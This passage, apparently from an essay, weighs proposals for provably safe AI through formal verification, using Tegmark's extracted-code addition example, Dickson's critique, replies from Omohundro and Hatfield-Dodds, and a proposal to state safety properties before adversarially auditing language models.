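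In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the paper's co-authors, describes a program that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the method the network had learned. The researchers then used Dafny, the language in which AWS checked Cedar, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The Python code provides the compact design that a trained network lacks. If this worked for more useful skills, people could run the proved code and discard the network. Tegmark concludes that such proofs are not impossible. He argues that the law should treat AI with general human-level abilities as it treats drugs, and forbid it unless its developers can give quantitative safety bounds.

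Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a known right answer and a short program, whereas developers train language models largely because nobody can write a program for what the models do. There may be no short program to extract from them. If developers keep running the network, they also have to show that it matches the extracted code, a question AWS could not answer about its own systems.

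Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the world can't be described accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about it. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, he says, and even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He finds it puzzling that advocates dismiss limits that engineers have understood for decades. On this view, the chip and cloud examples are misleading because the engineers proved things about artificial systems whose rules people had chosen, while the worst harms from AI would happen outside the computer.

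Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would help with finding proofs, which took Intel's engineers years, but it would help less with deciding what to prove. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says that one proposal involving biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

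The AWS specifications suggest a partial answer to Dickson. They allowed a disk to fail at any time without describing its physics, and the result held whatever the cause. A description of the world can be crude as long as it leaves nothing out. This works for a disk because only a few kinds of failure matter to the rest of the system. It also works for an agent's tool calls, where the surrounding software can limit what the model does. It doesn't work for a paragraph of advice, since nobody can list everything a reader might do with it. Dickson's argument is therefore strongest for harm that occurs through people or biology, and weakest for actions that software can block.

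Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes using AI to write formally verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of the AI itself. One possible position between his and Tegmark's is that the lesson from industry is to state what must go right and then search hard for exceptions. Much of the benefit at AWS came from writing the specification. ShardStore's engineers found subtle bugs by randomly testing a stated property, without searching every state. A team could similarly write down ten things a language model must never do, choose a judge for each, and look for violations with importance sampling or automated audits.

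AI companies already test their models adversarially, but writing the properties down first changes what a team can learn from those tests, even without the exhaustive search used in model checking. If a team states a property and a distribution of prompts, it can report a failure rate that others can measure again, instead of a collection of alarming conversations. Stating them also exposes disagreements about what counts as a failure before anyone sees the results. We don't yet know whether teams that work this way find more failures than teams that simply try scenarios, but this would be easy to test by having both audit the same model for the same number of weeks.
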